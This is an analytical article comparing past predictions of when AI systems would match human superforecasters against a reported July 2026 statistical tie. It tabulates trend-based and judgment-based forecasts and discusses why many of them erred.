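Todd thinks many forecasts, including his own, predicted progress that was too slow because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the recent acceleration would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Similarly, a straight line fitted across a change of pace has a slope between the old rate and the new one.

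In 2025 the forecaster de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions, and he doubted that they could produce new insights near the limits of human knowledge. By August 2026 AI was solving important open problems in mathematics, and he had concluded that AI forecasters were close to human performance. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, whose median date for AI to solve a mathematical problem of that kind was about 2054. Todd also writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

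### Predictions on forecasting platforms

In mid-2025, users of forecasting platforms gave very different dates depending on what counted as success:

- A bot would be among the top ten accounts on a Metaculus leaderboard by 11 February 2028, in the median forecast.
- An AI program would be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts by March 2031. The criteria were so strict that AI would have to be almost superhuman.
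- There was a 90% chance that an AI system would beat a team of human professionals in a forecasting tournament before 2030.

The first date now looks late, since bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup on 20 August 2026, almost 18 months earlier. That may not be the leaderboard the question refers to, but it is a similar achievement.

The tournament prediction is close to coming true, because the summer 2026 contest that Wilson reported ended in a statistical tie between Metaculus's bot team and its professionals. If the two teams stay equally good, the bots have about an even chance of finishing ahead each season and an 88% chance of finishing ahead at least once in three seasons. The odds are lower if the question requires a single bot to beat the whole human team.

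*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, included forecasting in a broader story about AI progress. In it, the best AI reaches the boundary between amateur and professional forecasters in May 2026 and forecasts better than any human by August 2027.

### How the dates compare with July 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute announced a statistical tie in July 2026, calling its results more consistent with parity than with outperformance. By early December, no published result had shown an AI system scoring significantly better overall, which a clear crossing would require.

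The table compares each prediction with both events. "Late" means the predicted date was after July 2026. For the panel, the calculation uses the middle of the median year.

| Prediction | Central date or range | Interval | Compared with the July 2026 tie | As a date for a clear AI lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **By trend** | | | | |
| ForecastBench thresholds of 2024, converted to dates | First half of 2025 | Up to June 2028, by computation | 12–18 months early | Too early |
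| Three record models, all questions, June 2025 | December 2028 | – | 29 months late | Could be right |
| Three record models, resolved questions, June 2025 | May 2034 | – | Almost 8 years late | Could be right |
| Lu, 2025 | Before May 2027 | – | Up to 10 months late | Could be right |
| Bastani and colleagues, October 2025 | November 2026 | December 2025 – January 2028 | 4 months late | Probably too early |
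| Bastani and colleagues, January 2026 | November 2026 | January 2026 – November 2027 | 4 months late | Probably too early |
| Kučinskas and colleagues, March 2026, Brier score | March 2027 | February 2026 – January 2028 | 8 months late | Could be right |
| Kučinskas and colleagues, March 2026, Brier Index | May 2027 | April 2026 – May 2028 | 10 months late | Could be right |
| *AI forecasting in 2026*, plain models against Metaculus's professionals | June 2027 | – | 11 months late | Could be right |
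| **By judgment** | | | | |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | May 2026 – August 2027 | – | Range includes July 2026 | Could be right |
| Personal estimate by the analyst who fitted the three-model lines, June 2025 | Mid-2026 | October 2025 – 2030 (80%) | About right | Too early |
| Cowen, 2025 | October 2026 – October 2027 | – | 3–15 months late | Could be right |
| Silver, 2025 | 2035 – 2040 | – | 9–14 years late | Could be right |
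| Panel superforecasters, February 2026 | 2028 | – | About 2 years late | Could be right |
| Panel experts, February 2026 | 2030 | – | About 4 years late | Could be right |
| Panel public, February 2026 | 2033 | – | About 7 years late | Could be right |

The November 2026 dates are probably too early for a clear lead, but this is uncertain because the institute waits 50 days before it ranks a new system. The Metaculus projection is also only roughly comparable with July 2026, because it concerns plain models and a different group of humans.

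We also can't test the March 2026 projection by checking whether an AI system has reached its stated target of 70.6 on the Brier Index, because published values shift as harder questions resolve, as Dominus explains. Lightning Rod put the superforecasters' own index at 69.3 in July, so a system that scored 70 that month would have been ahead of them but below the March target.

### A tie usually comes before a crossing

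July 2026 falls inside all four of the institute's intervals for overall parity, which are 22 to 25 months wide. The central dates were all later than July 2026, partly because the trend lines project when scores will be equal, while the July date is for a statistical tie, which normally comes first.

The July comparison would have missed a human lead of 0.010 about half the time. If models improve by 0.016 a year, the gap falls below 0.010 about seven months before it closes, so the October 2025 projection of equal scores in November 2026 implies a statistical tie from about April 2026. The March 2026 projection on the Brier score put equal scores later but had slower improvement, probably about 0.012 a year, so it implies a tie from about May.

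By this measure, both lines' projected dates for the tie fell two or three months before the institute announced it, and the October line was no more accurate than the March one. The effect is too small to explain errors of several years, such as those of the three-model lines or the panel's experts and public.

The projections for each question type can be tested more cleanly, because AI systems did reach the human score on both types. For dataset questions, the institute projected June 2026 in both its October and January posts, which was one month late. For market questions, its October projection of March 2026 was three months early, and its January projection of August 2026 was between one and two months late.

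### Good dates from doubtful models

The projected date of October for market questions was close, even though the trend behind it came partly from models copying market prices and could not have continued. Cassi's system, which reached the human score, did its own research.

Overall progress didn't follow a straight line either. The best entries trailed the superforecasters by 0.017 in both January and March 2026. In July, Cassi's p-value of 0.41 implied that it trailed by about a quarter of a standard error, or between 0.001 and 0.002. The published gap had shrunk by about 0.015 in four months, while a trend of 0.016 a year would have reduced it by 0.005. Delays in ranking new systems may have made the jump look more sudden than it was. The result came close to the projected dates, but nobody could have predicted a standstill followed by a jump from the trend line.

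More data helped at first. Lines drawn through three models gave dates that were years too late, and the October 2025 projection, which used more models and adjusted for difficulty, was much closer. But as further results came in, the central date stayed at November 2026 and then moved to 2027. The March update had no new record to add and showed no sign of the improvement the institute reported four months later.

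The analyst who fitted the three-model lines made a more accurate forecast by departing from them. He expected scaffolds to bring rapid gains, and the systems that reached parity did use scaffolds. His reasoning deserves some credit, but his 80% interval was more than four years wide, and with this many predictions, one would probably fall near July 2026 by chance.

People's memories of what forecasters expected also differ. Astral Codex Ten wrote in July 2026 that people who extend lines on graphs had "long predicted" AI would win in 2026 or 2027. That fits the projections from Lu's onwards, but the 2024 ForecastBench thresholds pointed to 2025, and the June 2025 trend lines pointed to 2028 and 2034. In November, Alexander wrote that AI forecasters had solved old problems more fully than "almost anyone thought possible just a year ago".

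### Almost a single test

The institute's four overall projections all have intervals that include July 2026, but this is closer to one success than to four. The projections use the same 2024 human forecasts and many of the same models, they all assume linear progress, and we are comparing them all with the same announcement. If something had changed the date of that announcement, they would all have looked better or worse together.

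The system from one company, Cassi, made a large difference to that announcement. Without it, the best systems would have been those from xAI and Google DeepMind, whose p-values of 0.14 to 0.16 correspond to a deficit of about one standard error. That deficit is at least 0.006, or four to five months of progress at the October rate.
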